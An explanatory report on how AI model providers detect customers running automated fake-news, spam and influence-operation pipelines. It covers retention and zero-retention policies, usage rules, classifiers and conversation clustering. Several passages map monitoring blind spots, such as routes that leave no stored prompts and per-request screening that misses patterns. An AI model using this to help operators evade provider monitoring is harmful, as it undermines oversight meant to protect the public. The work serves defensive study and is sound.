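# How AI model providers detect customers who run unattended automated publishing operations

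## What an unattended publishing operation looks like to the company supplying the model

An unattended publishing operation uses software to have an AI model write articles, posts or video scripts, and then publishes them with little or no human review of each item. Many of these operations are harmless, such as a shop generating its product descriptions or a sports site generating its match reports. Others fill invented news sites or write posts for networks of fake social media accounts. Some of those belong to influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. The companies that supply the models, known as providers, forbid deceptive operations and try to find the customers who run them. A provider handles the text before it is published but mostly can't see what happens to it afterwards.

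A customer uses a model by sending it a prompt, which is text containing instructions and any material to work on, and the model returns a reply. People type prompts into a chat window, while software sends them through an API (application programming interface), which accepts requests from other programs at any hour. Each request carries a key, in effect a long password, that ties it to an account the provider can bill or ban. One person can open many accounts, so investigators care more about the operator, the person or organisation behind one or more accounts. The request to the model is usually one step in a pipeline, the automated process that turns source material into a published item, and the provider may have no access to the machines that run the other steps.

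### A fake-news pipeline in Bangladesh

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains a small and unusually complete example of an unattended publishing operation. The report covers misuse that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, used Claude to invent news in Bengali. The stories favoured the Awami League, which has been out of power since the July 2024 uprising, and accused its rivals of being foreign agents. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of this. The operator chose video and livestreams over articles because the intended audience was rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator wanted the material simple enough "so even village people understand", and wrote in internal communications that "no one knows the news is fake".

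The pipeline began with a custom program called "fake_news_3.py", which called Claude through the API. Each time, it requested 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Claude does not generate images, so the operator probably took those prompts to another company's model. The operator's tools turned the text into sound and pictures as the output moved through fixed cloud-storage folders, including a Google Drive folder that held the videos. A second script uploaded the videos in bulk through YouTube's API, on a schedule run by a third-party continuous integration service, which programmers normally use to test and release code automatically. Anthropic says in one place that the operator set the schedule a month ahead, and in another that the script queued videos months in advance.

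On either figure, a ban by Anthropic stops new stories but not the videos already queued at YouTube. Only YouTube can remove those, so Anthropic passed its indicators (the technical traces by which others can recognise the operation) to the platforms concerned. The finished product depended on Anthropic, Google, the scheduling service, Facebook, TikTok and probably a second model provider, each of which held only part of it.

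Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts. Dividing each total by its share of the package gives the same answer:

- 1,500 headlines ÷ 15 = 100 batches
- 300 stories ÷ 3 = 100 batches
- 1,500 image prompts ÷ 15 = 100 batches

So the known output amounts to about a hundred runs of one program. The operator rotated through 29 accounts to avoid usage limits and detection, and Anthropic does not say how the runs were divided among them. If we assume an even split, each account made about 3.4 runs (100 ÷ 29), producing roughly fifty headlines and ten stories, which is as much as a press office could ask for in an afternoon.

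The assumption makes little difference. If one account had made half of all the runs, it would have produced 150 stories, which is still a small workload for an API. If the true output was ten times the minimum, an even split would give each account about a hundred stories. A threshold low enough to flag either figure would also flag a great many newsletters, shops and marketing departments. The identical 15-3-15 package recurring across accounts is therefore a much better signal than the amount of text each account produced. After banning the accounts, Anthropic built detections around what it calls the operation's behavioural signatures, which are recurring patterns of use by which it hopes to recognise the same operator under a new name.

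### The building stage and the circulating stage

A social media site usually notices an influence operation after its posts have begun to circulate. Anthropic points out that a model provider may see the same operation earlier, while its operator is still planning the campaign, choosing targets and writing the material. The two companies therefore hold different evidence about the same operation.

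One video from Gaibandha appears on YouTube as a clip in Bengali accusing a politician. YouTube can see which account uploaded it and by what route, who follows the channel, how many people watched and what they commented, but nothing in the clip states that the accusation was made up. In the provider's records, the same item is a request for a fabricated story, sent by a program with "fake news" in its file name and fulfilled in a batch with two others. The provider may therefore find intent stated plainly in a prompt, where a platform has to infer it. The provider may also see the operation's code. Anthropic does not explain how it learned of the upload script and the folders, but it was probably through the conversations themselves, since people who have a model write or repair their software normally paste the software in.

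Anthropic writes that its visibility ends once an operation is live, and that it then relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting. In the Bangladeshi case, it found matching videos this way on several channels and profiles across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. It did not identify the specific channels that had published the entire output, and it found no evidence of a wider audience. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Three of the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation's content has spread, because the videos had appeared on multiple channels on more than one platform. It faced the same limit with much larger outlets when it removed four accounts that fed Russian state media. It could match some of Claude's output to published items, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but it could not tell what share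 of the outlets' total output had come through Claude.

Whether a company sees one operator or many depends on how the operation is set up. The Bangladeshi operator looked like 29 customers to Anthropic. By contrast, LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used a single Claude account to write for about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had its own bylines and X account, so it looked like a separate local newsroom to readers, while Anthropic saw one customer who requested the same rigid format in every prompt.

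### What the records contain and how long they last

A provider has records of both the text itself and the data around it. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, calls the second kind "system data" and includes in it account information, usage statistics, billing information, support requests and structured output schemas. A schema is a template that a customer's software sends to set the format of the reply, such as a list of fifteen headlines followed by three stories. If a pipeline uses schemas, the provider's system data can therefore contain an outline of what it publishes, separate from the text. The provider can also spot a program that runs at the same minute every night from the request times alone.

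Network addresses and phone numbers belong to the same group. Operators take trouble to disguise them, which is some evidence of their value. Anthropic describes operators who connected through virtual private networks, which replace the customer's network address with another, who verified accounts with foreign phone numbers, and who reached Claude through third-party services that masked their location. In three linked Iranian cases, users hid their country when they registered, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but revealed it by repeatedly naming their locations, institutions and roles in conversation with the model. Anthropic used public sources and account telemetry, the technical data an account generates in use, to confirm one of the links, to a director-level official at a state propaganda body.

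Providers delete the text of prompts and replies sooner than their other records. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the ordinary limit for prompts and replies sent through the API. If a classifier, a program that scores a request or reply for signs of a forbidden use, flags a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. The same limits apply to flagged chats on consumer accounts. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, replies and classifier results, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Google keeps prompts, accompanying context and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect violations.

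These retention periods determine how far back an investigator can read. If the program in Gaibandha had run once a day, its hundred runs would have taken more than three months, and by the last day an ordinary 30-day store would have held fewer than a third of them. The provider would still have the rest only where a classifier had already flagged them. For that reason alone, early flags are useful even when they are rather uncertain. Providers keep classifier scores for years longer than text, so a provider may know that an account once aroused suspicion but no longer have the text that caused it.

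### Zero data retention

Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, work under rules that make it hard to leave their text with a supplier. Providers offer them zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store prompts and replies after returning the answer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers request this arrangement through the sales team, and Anthropic enables it for each organisation separately.

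Despite the name, Anthropic may still keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years under these agreements, and it also retains the results of its safety classifiers. The agreements don't cover several features that need storage to work, and these features suit automation. Batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later, involves 29 days of storage. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. When Anthropic hosts agents (models that take a series of actions with tools towards a goal), their transcripts have no expiry date and stay until the customer deletes them. An operator who wanted to leave no text behind would have to give up the convenience of these features.

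OpenAI offers a comparable agreement, subject to its prior approval, and reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models and customers. Under its Safety Retention policy, which is limited to investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it, after giving the customer written notice. The notice is a fair safeguard for a hospital, but it would warn a customer running fake newsrooms. OpenAI does not say whether influence operations count as severe enough to trigger the measure.

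Under zero data retention, a provider mainly loses the ability to compare requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing safety systems for such customers evaluate each interaction individually. A hundred requests for fifteen headlines each would be checked one at a time and never compared. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its own checks and, from June 2026, made 30 days of storage a condition of using its strongest models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its examples include espionage, data extortion and repeated attempts to get past a model's safeguards, but not propaganda.

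Regulated customers objected, and both companies have since designed systems that let software review a customer's past traffic without letting the company's staff read it. The systems differ in who receives the alerts. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags directly to the customer, whose own staff handle them. This works well when the culprit is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key, but if the customer itself is responsible, the alert goes only to the culprit. The risk is probably small for now, since Anthropic designed the scheme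 with large banks and other established companies, and the signals it mentions concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials.

A lone operator running 29 accounts is unlikely to persuade a sales team to grant such an agreement. A working advertising agency with ordinary clients has a better chance, and Anthropic found firms of that kind behind two of its nine influence cases.

### Resellers and applications built on top

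Many customers buy access to a model from a cloud company instead of the model's maker, and the cloud company may then hold the records. Anthropic processes the data when customers call its own API, when they use Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, and when they choose the versions on Amazon's and Google's clouds that Anthropic runs itself. The cloud company processes the data on Amazon Bedrock and on the version that Google manages. A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) can therefore call the same Claude model by two routes, one that leaves the prompts with Anthropic and one that leaves them with Amazon. If an operator used both, neither company could reconstruct all of the operator's activity from its own records alone.

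When a customer builds an application on a model, the provider may be unable to tell the application's users apart. Suppose a small company sells a tool that uses a model to draft blog posts and then schedules them. Prompts from all of the tool's users reach the provider under the company's single account, so a propagandist among them has no separate account for the provider to examine. Microsoft has offered its Azure customers an analysis that picks out potentially abusive end users, but it works only if the customer's software sends a user identifier with each request. Anthropic's API has a comparable feature, profiles of end customers, which also depends on data from the company that makes the application. Without that data, a provider that spots a stream of abusive prompts can ask the company for help or cut off every user of the tool.

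### What Azure, Bedrock and Google Cloud store

Microsoft describes how it monitors the models it sells directly on Azure, which include OpenAI's. Filters check each prompt and reply for harmful content in real time, and an abuse-monitoring system looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of the rules. If it finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies for review. By default, other AI models carry out this review, and Microsoft does not store the text for this step. If a case needs human review, the text goes into a data store that separates each customer's material and is located in the region where the customer's service runs. The reviewers are authorised Microsoft employees, and OpenAI never receives the prompts. Reviewers work from secured computers, look up individual requests by number and need a manager's approval each time. For services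 in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

Except in severe or recurring cases, Microsoft then typically lets customers explain or correct the behaviour before it suspends them. Customers with sensitive data can also apply for modified abuse monitoring, which removes both the storage and the human review, but only if a Microsoft account team manages them or they belong to an eligible programme. Automated review may still run on each request as it is made, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

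AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets Bedrock customers choose how much storage they allow, from none up to storage with human review by AWS. Each model requires a minimum level, and Bedrock refuses a request if the customer's setting is below it. If the model requires no storage, Bedrock stores nothing, even if the customer's setting allows it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, when AWS suspects abuse it may email the account holder to ask how they use the service, and it may suspend those who break the terms or fail to answer.

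Google likewise varies its monitoring by model. Classifiers scan the traffic to most of its own models on Google Cloud, and the company logs prompts only if the classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. Authorised employees may then read the flagged prompts and contact the customer, with suspension as the last resort. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Google logs everything from the start for outside models that it designates "Advanced AI".

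| Service and model | What the cloud company stores | How long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | – | Nobody |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's models apart from the open-weight ones | Traffic that a classifier has flagged | Up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable | All prompts and replies | Up to 30 days | Automated systems; AWS staff for human review |
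| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts, after a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos, GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and replies | Up to 30 days | Automated systems; authorised Google employees for flagged prompts |

Google may also turn logged text into anonymised "shingles" and analyse patterns of use, though it lists this technique only for a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Shingles are short overlapping fragments, and comparing them is a standard way to find passages that recur with small changes, so the technique would be well suited to finding mass-produced text.

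Companies have published conflicting accounts of whether the maker of a model ever sees what a cloud company has stored. AWS says it shares nothing with model makers today. Google tells customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's environment.

For publishing operations, the choice of model may matter more than that dispute. Inventing headlines does not require the most capable model. The misuse in Anthropic's September report ran on Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic's required 30-day storage for Fable and Mythos would therefore not have covered the influence cases. An operator who moved a pipeline like the one in Gaibandha to Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock would leave no stored prompts with Amazon or Anthropic. If the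 same pipeline called GPT Luna through Google Cloud, up to a month of prompts would be stored.

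## What the providers' rules forbid

Providers sell automation through their APIs, batch processing and hosted agents, so a script that calls a model overnight and publishes the reply looks like ordinary paid use unless something else counts against it.

In November 2026, Anthropic dropped its only rule aimed specifically at automatic publishing. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in effect from June 2024, classed as high-risk any integration used to "automatically generate content and publish it for external consumption". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that this category has disappeared, and that the version replaced in November had required human review and disclosure of AI use for it. The 2024 version, by contrast, required review by a qualified professional only for advice, recommendations or subjective decisions that directly affected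 individuals, and merely encouraged it for other content. A football report is hardly advice, so an unattended sports site may not have needed an editor under that version.

### The current texts

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024 and is much shorter than either. Most of the relevant clauses in Anthropic's policy are prohibitions that apply to every user, including people who use Claude through a cloud company or a third-party application.

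Two help pages add examples. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, as of July 2026, lists forbidden work for agents, and OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, as of September, lists the campaign material the company bars. People with personal OpenAI accounts also accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, which include a disclosure rule.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
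|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Forbids generating or distributing it | Forbids it | Forbids content that facilitates it |
| Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Forbids networks of fake or seemingly independent accounts and outlets, and building tools for them | No separate clause; forbids deceit in general and faked grassroots support in campaigns | No separate clause; forbids "deceptive actions" |
| Impersonation | Forbids posing as real people or outlets, and inventing new ones, to mislead | Forbids it | Forbids posing as a real individual, living or dead, without disclosure, in order to deceive |
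| Fake engagement | Forbids fake reviews, and agents that produce artificial likes or comments | Forbids fake endorsements, testimonials and comments in campaigns | No separate clause |
| Political campaigning | No general ban; forbids deception and voter suppression | Forbids campaign messages produced at scale or sent automatically | No general ban; forbids misleading claims about democratic processes, in order to deceive |
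| Disclosure of AI use | Requires it of chatbots and agents that communicate directly with the public | Forbids holders of personal accounts to present output as human-made | Forbids claiming that a human alone made the content, in order to deceive |
| Agents | Makes users responsible for what their agents do | Forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review | Forbids unsupervised automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk domains |

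OpenAI's examples of sensitive areas include credit, migration and medicine, but not publishing. Anthropic's new list of high-risk areas also omits publishing, and it exempts general information. An automated site can therefore explain how investing works without an editor, but a qualified person has to check any advice on which fund a particular reader should buy.

Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns is new, but the company says it had already banned the conduct. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the restrictions were previously in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic merged them after finding state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The new section covers both political and commercial deception, which fits Anthropic's finding that one operation in Kenya used the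 same template for politics and retail brands.

This section forbids customers from spreading articles through seemingly independent sites to hide their common source, even if every article is accurate. It also forbids using Claude to write the posting software for such a network, even if another company's model writes the posts. Anthropic also bans selling these services, a clause that fits the advertising agencies among its cases.

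The companies differ most on politics. OpenAI forbids a party from using its models to write an email to each supporter, even if the email discloses that AI wrote it and a staff member reads every message before it goes out. The ban covers messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but a speechwriter may still use the model to draft remarks that a person will deliver.

Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules on political campaigning. In 2024 it forbade promoting any candidate, party or political issue. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced that ban with a narrower one on deceptive uses and voter targeting. In November 2026, Rijo reports, the company removed its rule against targeting people by their individual profiles. The party's labelled emails now appear to be acceptable on Claude. OpenAI can therefore act on the content and scale of campaign messages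 alone, whereas Anthropic needs some sign of deception before it can act.

### Forbidden purposes and forbidden means of access

Customers can also break the rules through how their software accesses the model, regardless of what it writes. Providers sell personal subscriptions to people who type into an app, and charge businesses separately for API access. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid bots and scripts unless they use an API key or Anthropic has explicitly allowed them. OpenAI's terms for individuals likewise ban extracting output automatically and bypassing usage limits. OpenAI's *Business terms* permit automated extraction through the API but forbid trading API keys.

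Other clauses restrict middlemen. Anthropic bans services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which program is making them. OpenAI requires its approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for an ordinary application that uses a model. It can be hard for customers to tell which software is allowed. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that Google clarified which outside tools may connect to Antigravity, its coding product, after a dispute over a developer's suspended account.

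Customers often break the rules on how they may access a model without breaking the rules on what they may use it for, or the reverse. A birdwatcher who runs a script through a personal subscription to caption photographs breaks the access rules but deceives nobody. The French agency LKM Company ran its invented newsrooms from one Claude account, and nothing in Anthropic's report of the case suggests improper access. The operator in Gaibandha broke both kinds of rules by inventing news and by rotating accounts to avoid detection, which Anthropic forbids separately.

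Access violations are usually easier to prove than a deceptive purpose, because most of the evidence is in the provider's own records. The provider can see what kind of account sent a request and estimate whether software sent it. To prove a deceptive purpose, it may need to know who owns a website and what its readers believe about it. The provider can close an account for an access violation without settling those questions, but the violation is weak evidence of deceit, because hobbyists and programmers in a hurry break the same rules.

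### How monitoring replaced review before launch

OpenAI once tried to settle the question of purpose before a customer's product went live. The changelog attached to its usage policies records the change:

- In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts.
- In March 2021, it added detailed requirements for uses that it judged case by case.
- In January 2022, it simplified its guidelines for copywriting and for writing and editing articles.
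- In March 2022, it reorganised the guidelines around "App Review", under which developers submitted their applications and waited for approval.
- In October 2022, it let developers who complied with its policies go ahead without waiting.
- In November 2022, it stopped requiring them to register applications at all, and announced that it would use "a combination of automated and manual methods" to look for violations.

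Under the old system, developers had to describe their product, and OpenAI could ask what it was for and who would read its output. It could later compare the answers with the traffic. Applicants could lie, and staff could hardly have interviewed every customer as the business grew. Without registration, OpenAI has to work out the purpose mostly from the traffic. It still requires prior approval in a few cases, including the middlemen described above and uses in national security.

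OpenAI kept conditions for some published writing in its *Sharing & publication policy*, which allows customers to publish work written partly with its API if they put their own or their company's name on it and disclose the role of AI "in a way that no reader could possibly miss". Its examples are a book and a collection of short stories. It is much less clear that the same conditions apply to ten thousand web pages.

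### The EU's disclosure duty

Anthropic's disclosure rule covers chatbots and agents that communicate with people, so it does not apply to published articles. The EU's AI Act does cover some articles. Article 50 requires "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

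Publishers are exempt from the duty if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (A separate exemption covers uses that the law authorises in fighting crime.) For example, a newspaper needs no label on an AI-written report about a council budget if its editor checks the report and the newspaper answers for it as publisher. An unattended operation, almost by definition, has no human review or editorial control, so it needs a label whenever it writes on such matters for European readers.

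The exception is weak because the Article sets no minimum standard for the review. An operator could pay someone to approve two hundred articles an hour and name a shell company as publisher. A regulator might well reject this as a sham, but would first have to find out how the operation worked.

The duty to label falls on the publisher, not the model provider. But a missing label can also breach the provider's rules, because Anthropic and Google forbid uses that break applicable law, and OpenAI's terms for individuals require users to comply with it. The publisher adds the label to the finished page, which the provider rarely sees.

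### Three invented customers

The first example is a company that feeds official forecasts for 2,000 towns into a model each night and publishes a paragraph for every town at five in the morning, with a notice on each page that AI wrote the text and nobody checked it. None of the three providers forbids this, even though the company generates more stories in one night than Anthropic counted in the whole Bangladeshi case. Running the same script through a personal Claude or ChatGPT subscription would break the access rules.

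If the model invents a storm warning in a forecast, the site has published misleading information about an event. Anthropic prohibits this without mentioning intent, while Google's clauses on misleading claims mostly require intent to deceive. Anthropic seems unlikely to ban a customer over one bad forecast, but it doesn't say what error rate would turn carelessness into a violation.

The second customer owns sixty websites about gardening, pets and kitchen equipment. Software picks popular search terms, a model writes the articles, and the owner earns money from advertising. The articles are dull and mostly correct. The pages don't name the owner or carry an AI label.

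All three providers ban spam, but none defines it in its usage policy. The word usually means unwanted messages, whereas readers come to these pages themselves, so a reviewer could reasonably decide either way on whether the pages count as spam. Anthropic also prohibits getting around the terms of other platforms, so the farm may break Anthropic's rules by breaking a search engine's. Anthropic's new clause on manipulating search engines and AI answers applies if the content misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence. It would clearly cover sixty sites that pose as unconnected reviewers and recommend the same lawnmower, but it might not cover sixty sites on unrelated subjects that don't mention their owner.

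Whether a site breaks these rules depends partly on its bylines. If the owner invents a gardener with thirty years' experience and puts her name on the articles, the site misrepresents its authorship under Anthropic's clause and comes close to the claim of purely human work that Google forbids. Both cases are weaker without the name. But the publishing software may add the bylines after the model has replied, and then the provider's records would look the same with or without the name. EU law probably doesn't help much, since pet care is rarely a matter of public interest.

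Anthropic has given itself more room to act in doubtful cases like this one. Rijo points out that the company used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation, and now reserves that right if it suspects one. Anthropic has also added warnings and limits on use to its list of possible responses, so it could ask the farm's owner for an explanation before closing any accounts.

The third customer runs a newspaper for a real town where it has no office. The reporters do not exist, and a company with a planning application before the council secretly pays for the coverage. Anthropic forbids the invented outlet, the invented staff and the hidden sponsorship, even if every fact in the paper is true. OpenAI can rely on its ban on deceit, and also on its campaigning rules if the paper began producing articles for a council candidate. Google's impersonation clause covers only real individuals,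 so for made-up reporters Google would have to use its broader ban on deceptive actions or its rule against false claims of human authorship.

The rules are less clear about a real publisher that produces forty town editions from one distant office. It might print its company name at the foot of each page but use shared pen names and write as though it had staff in every town. Anthropic would have to decide whether the publisher means to mislead readers about where the news comes from. EU law requires no AI label if an editor reviews the articles and the company takes responsibility for them. The publisher and the fake newspaper could send the model the same request, such as to turn council minutes into 300 words for local readers.

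## Why single requests reveal little, and how conversations are grouped instead

A classifier would give similar scores to a request from the fake newspaper and one from the real publisher, because the text doesn't show who owns the paper or whether its reporters exist. Providers therefore also compare requests, either across many accounts or across one customer's traffic over time.

### How a classifier screens a request

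Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic either gives them written instructions or trains them further for the task. Several can run at once during a conversation, each looking for a particular kind of harm. If a classifier's result suggests that a user may be generating spam, Anthropic can change the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text a model reads before the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. A pattern of violations can lead to a warning or, if severe, account closure.

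This works best when the request itself is objectionable. The operator in Gaibandha asked for invented news, and a classifier could in principle have caught that from one prompt. But most of the text a publishing operation needs is text that providers willingly sell. Microsoft's content filter for OpenAI's models sorts text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), each with four levels of severity. Neither a product description nor a soberly worded article about a mining deal fits any of them. Microsoft also uses scores from this kind of content classification as one of the signals in its abuse monitoring.

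Rewritten news is just as hard to judge. LKM, the French agency behind the invented newsrooms, had Claude rewrite real journalists' articles with a different political slant for each audience. An editor at a partisan but legitimate magazine might ask for the same thing. LKM broke Anthropic's rules by secretly running all the newsrooms, and no one could tell that from a single article.

Giving the classifier more context is of limited help in detecting automated publishing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic researchers, describes classifiers that judge a reply together with the conversation that led to it. Classifiers that need little compute screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to ones that need more. The system is designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. In those cases, the earlier conversation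 often shows what an innocent-looking reply means. But a publishing pipeline can open a new conversation for every item, so the full context may be a single article.

A provider also cannot simply make its classifiers stricter. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the company wants to avoid acting against harmless content.

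### Spam that looked like marketing

*AkiraBot*, an April 2025 report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a program that advertised a search-optimisation service of doubtful quality through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. The program's logs listed more than 420,000 targeted domains, and its messages had reached at least 80,000 of them since September 2024.

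The program used OpenAI's API to write the messages. The standing instruction described the model as "a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages". For each target, the program supplied the site's name and some text copied from its pages, which the model used to fill in a template. Each message contained a short description of the recipient's business, as though someone had looked at it.

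A salesperson might make the same request before writing to a possible client. The abuse was sending the results to hundreds of thousands of businesses that hadn't asked for them, and OpenAI's model wasn't involved in that step.

The model worded each message differently, which made the spam harder for websites to filter. OpenAI could notice it more easily because the instructions behind the messages stayed much the same. Every version of the program that SentinelLABS found used one of the same two API keys, so most of the evidence was probably in one or two customers' traffic. But a legitimate mailing tool could also send many similar marketing requests under one key.

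OpenAI disabled a key after SentinelLABS shared its research, and said it would disable any associated assets as its investigation continued. It mentioned only one key in its statement and didn't say whether its own systems had already detected the traffic.

### Grouping conversations by meaning

Anthropic published a method for comparing large numbers of conversations in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that produces a map of what people use Claude for, without anyone having to decide in advance what to look for. It works in five steps:

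1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. A typical answer might be "write search keywords for a plumbing firm". Software records simpler facts, such as the number of turns, directly.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Answers with similar meanings get nearby positions.
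3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into a chosen number of groups, k. It starts with k centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. The total squared distance between the vectors and their centres falls until the groups settle.
4. A model examines a sample from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and a short description.
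5. The system arranges the clusters into broader categories and displays them on a map that an analyst can search, sort and colour.

Tamkin and colleagues imagine an analyst who explores the writing category, finds a large cluster titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimisation), and marks it for review. A search for repeated text might miss such a cluster if the operator varied the prompts. Clio compares descriptions of the task, so differently worded requests for the same thing should still end up close together.

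Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics were already known. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation, so Anthropic can afford to run it often. However, the accuracy test only measured how well Clio recognises topics, not whether it can tell a coordinated group of accounts from unrelated users with the same interest.

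### The safety version and what it found

Anthropic uses one version of Clio to study how people use its models and another to detect abuse. In the research version, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and a model then removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information. The abuse-detection version skips both steps, and its results can be traced to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results.

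Without the minimum cluster sizes, an investigator can find operators who use few accounts. LKM ran its whole network from one Claude account, so the research version would have discarded a cluster of only LKM's articles, no matter how many there were.

Tamkin and colleagues report three abuses that the safety version revealed in traffic from free and paid personal accounts on Claude.ai. The one closest to automated publishing was a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated, and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues don't explain what evidence of coordination staff found beyond the shared topic.

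In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Here the content itself broke the rules, but Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for one such violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. A shared prompt structure is stronger evidence of a common operator than a shared topic, because two strangers are much less likely to write the same elaborate prompt than to want keywords about the same product.

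The remaining case involved several accounts with a large amount of suspicious traffic. An investigation found that they were reselling access to Claude without permission. A reseller's accounts can look coordinated even though their traffic may come from many unrelated people.

These results show that grouping can find abuse that no single conversation reveals, but they come from a consumer product. The pipeline in Gaibandha, like most software, used the API. Anthropic also runs the safety version on part of its API traffic, excluding some accounts, such as trusted organisations with zero data retention, but Tamkin and colleagues published none of the API results.

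Anthropic also used Clio before the 2024 US elections. Claude picked out conversations about American politics and voting, Clio grouped them, and staff searched the clusters for unexpected harms. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which its rules prohibited at the time.

### Checking the classifiers against the groups

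Clusters can also show where classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model give each conversation in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which means that average concern scores account for about half the variation in flag rates between clusters.

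The researchers treated the concern scores as the correct answers for this comparison. They had found the scoring reliable, but it was still the judgement of one Claude model, which may miss the same things as Anthropic's classifiers. Where the scores and the classifiers disagreed, the researchers could examine the relevant clusters.

The classifiers wrongly flagged conversations about résumés and job applications, perhaps because these contain personal details like those found in attempts to track people. They also wrongly flagged harmless security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. But they often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation of it. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored" novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on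 sensitive themes.

None of these examples concerns fake news or spam, so they can't be used to estimate how often the classifiers miss a publishing operation. The gap in translation would still be worth testing on fake news and spam, because operators such as LKM publish in many languages.

Providers can also use findings from their investigations to screen single requests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists better classifiers as one result of its investigations. Once investigators know an operator's template, an automated check that takes little compute can look for it in each new request until the operator changes the template.

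### Summarising one customer's traffic

Unlike Clio, which looks across many users, a second method from Anthropic looks closely at one user at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company used this method to monitor a feature, released in October 2024, that let Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing.

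A single request to click a button on a website reveals little about its purpose. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A conventional monitor scores each interaction and might then calculate what share of a user's requests broke the rules. If every click scores zero, the share is also zero, even after a million clicks.

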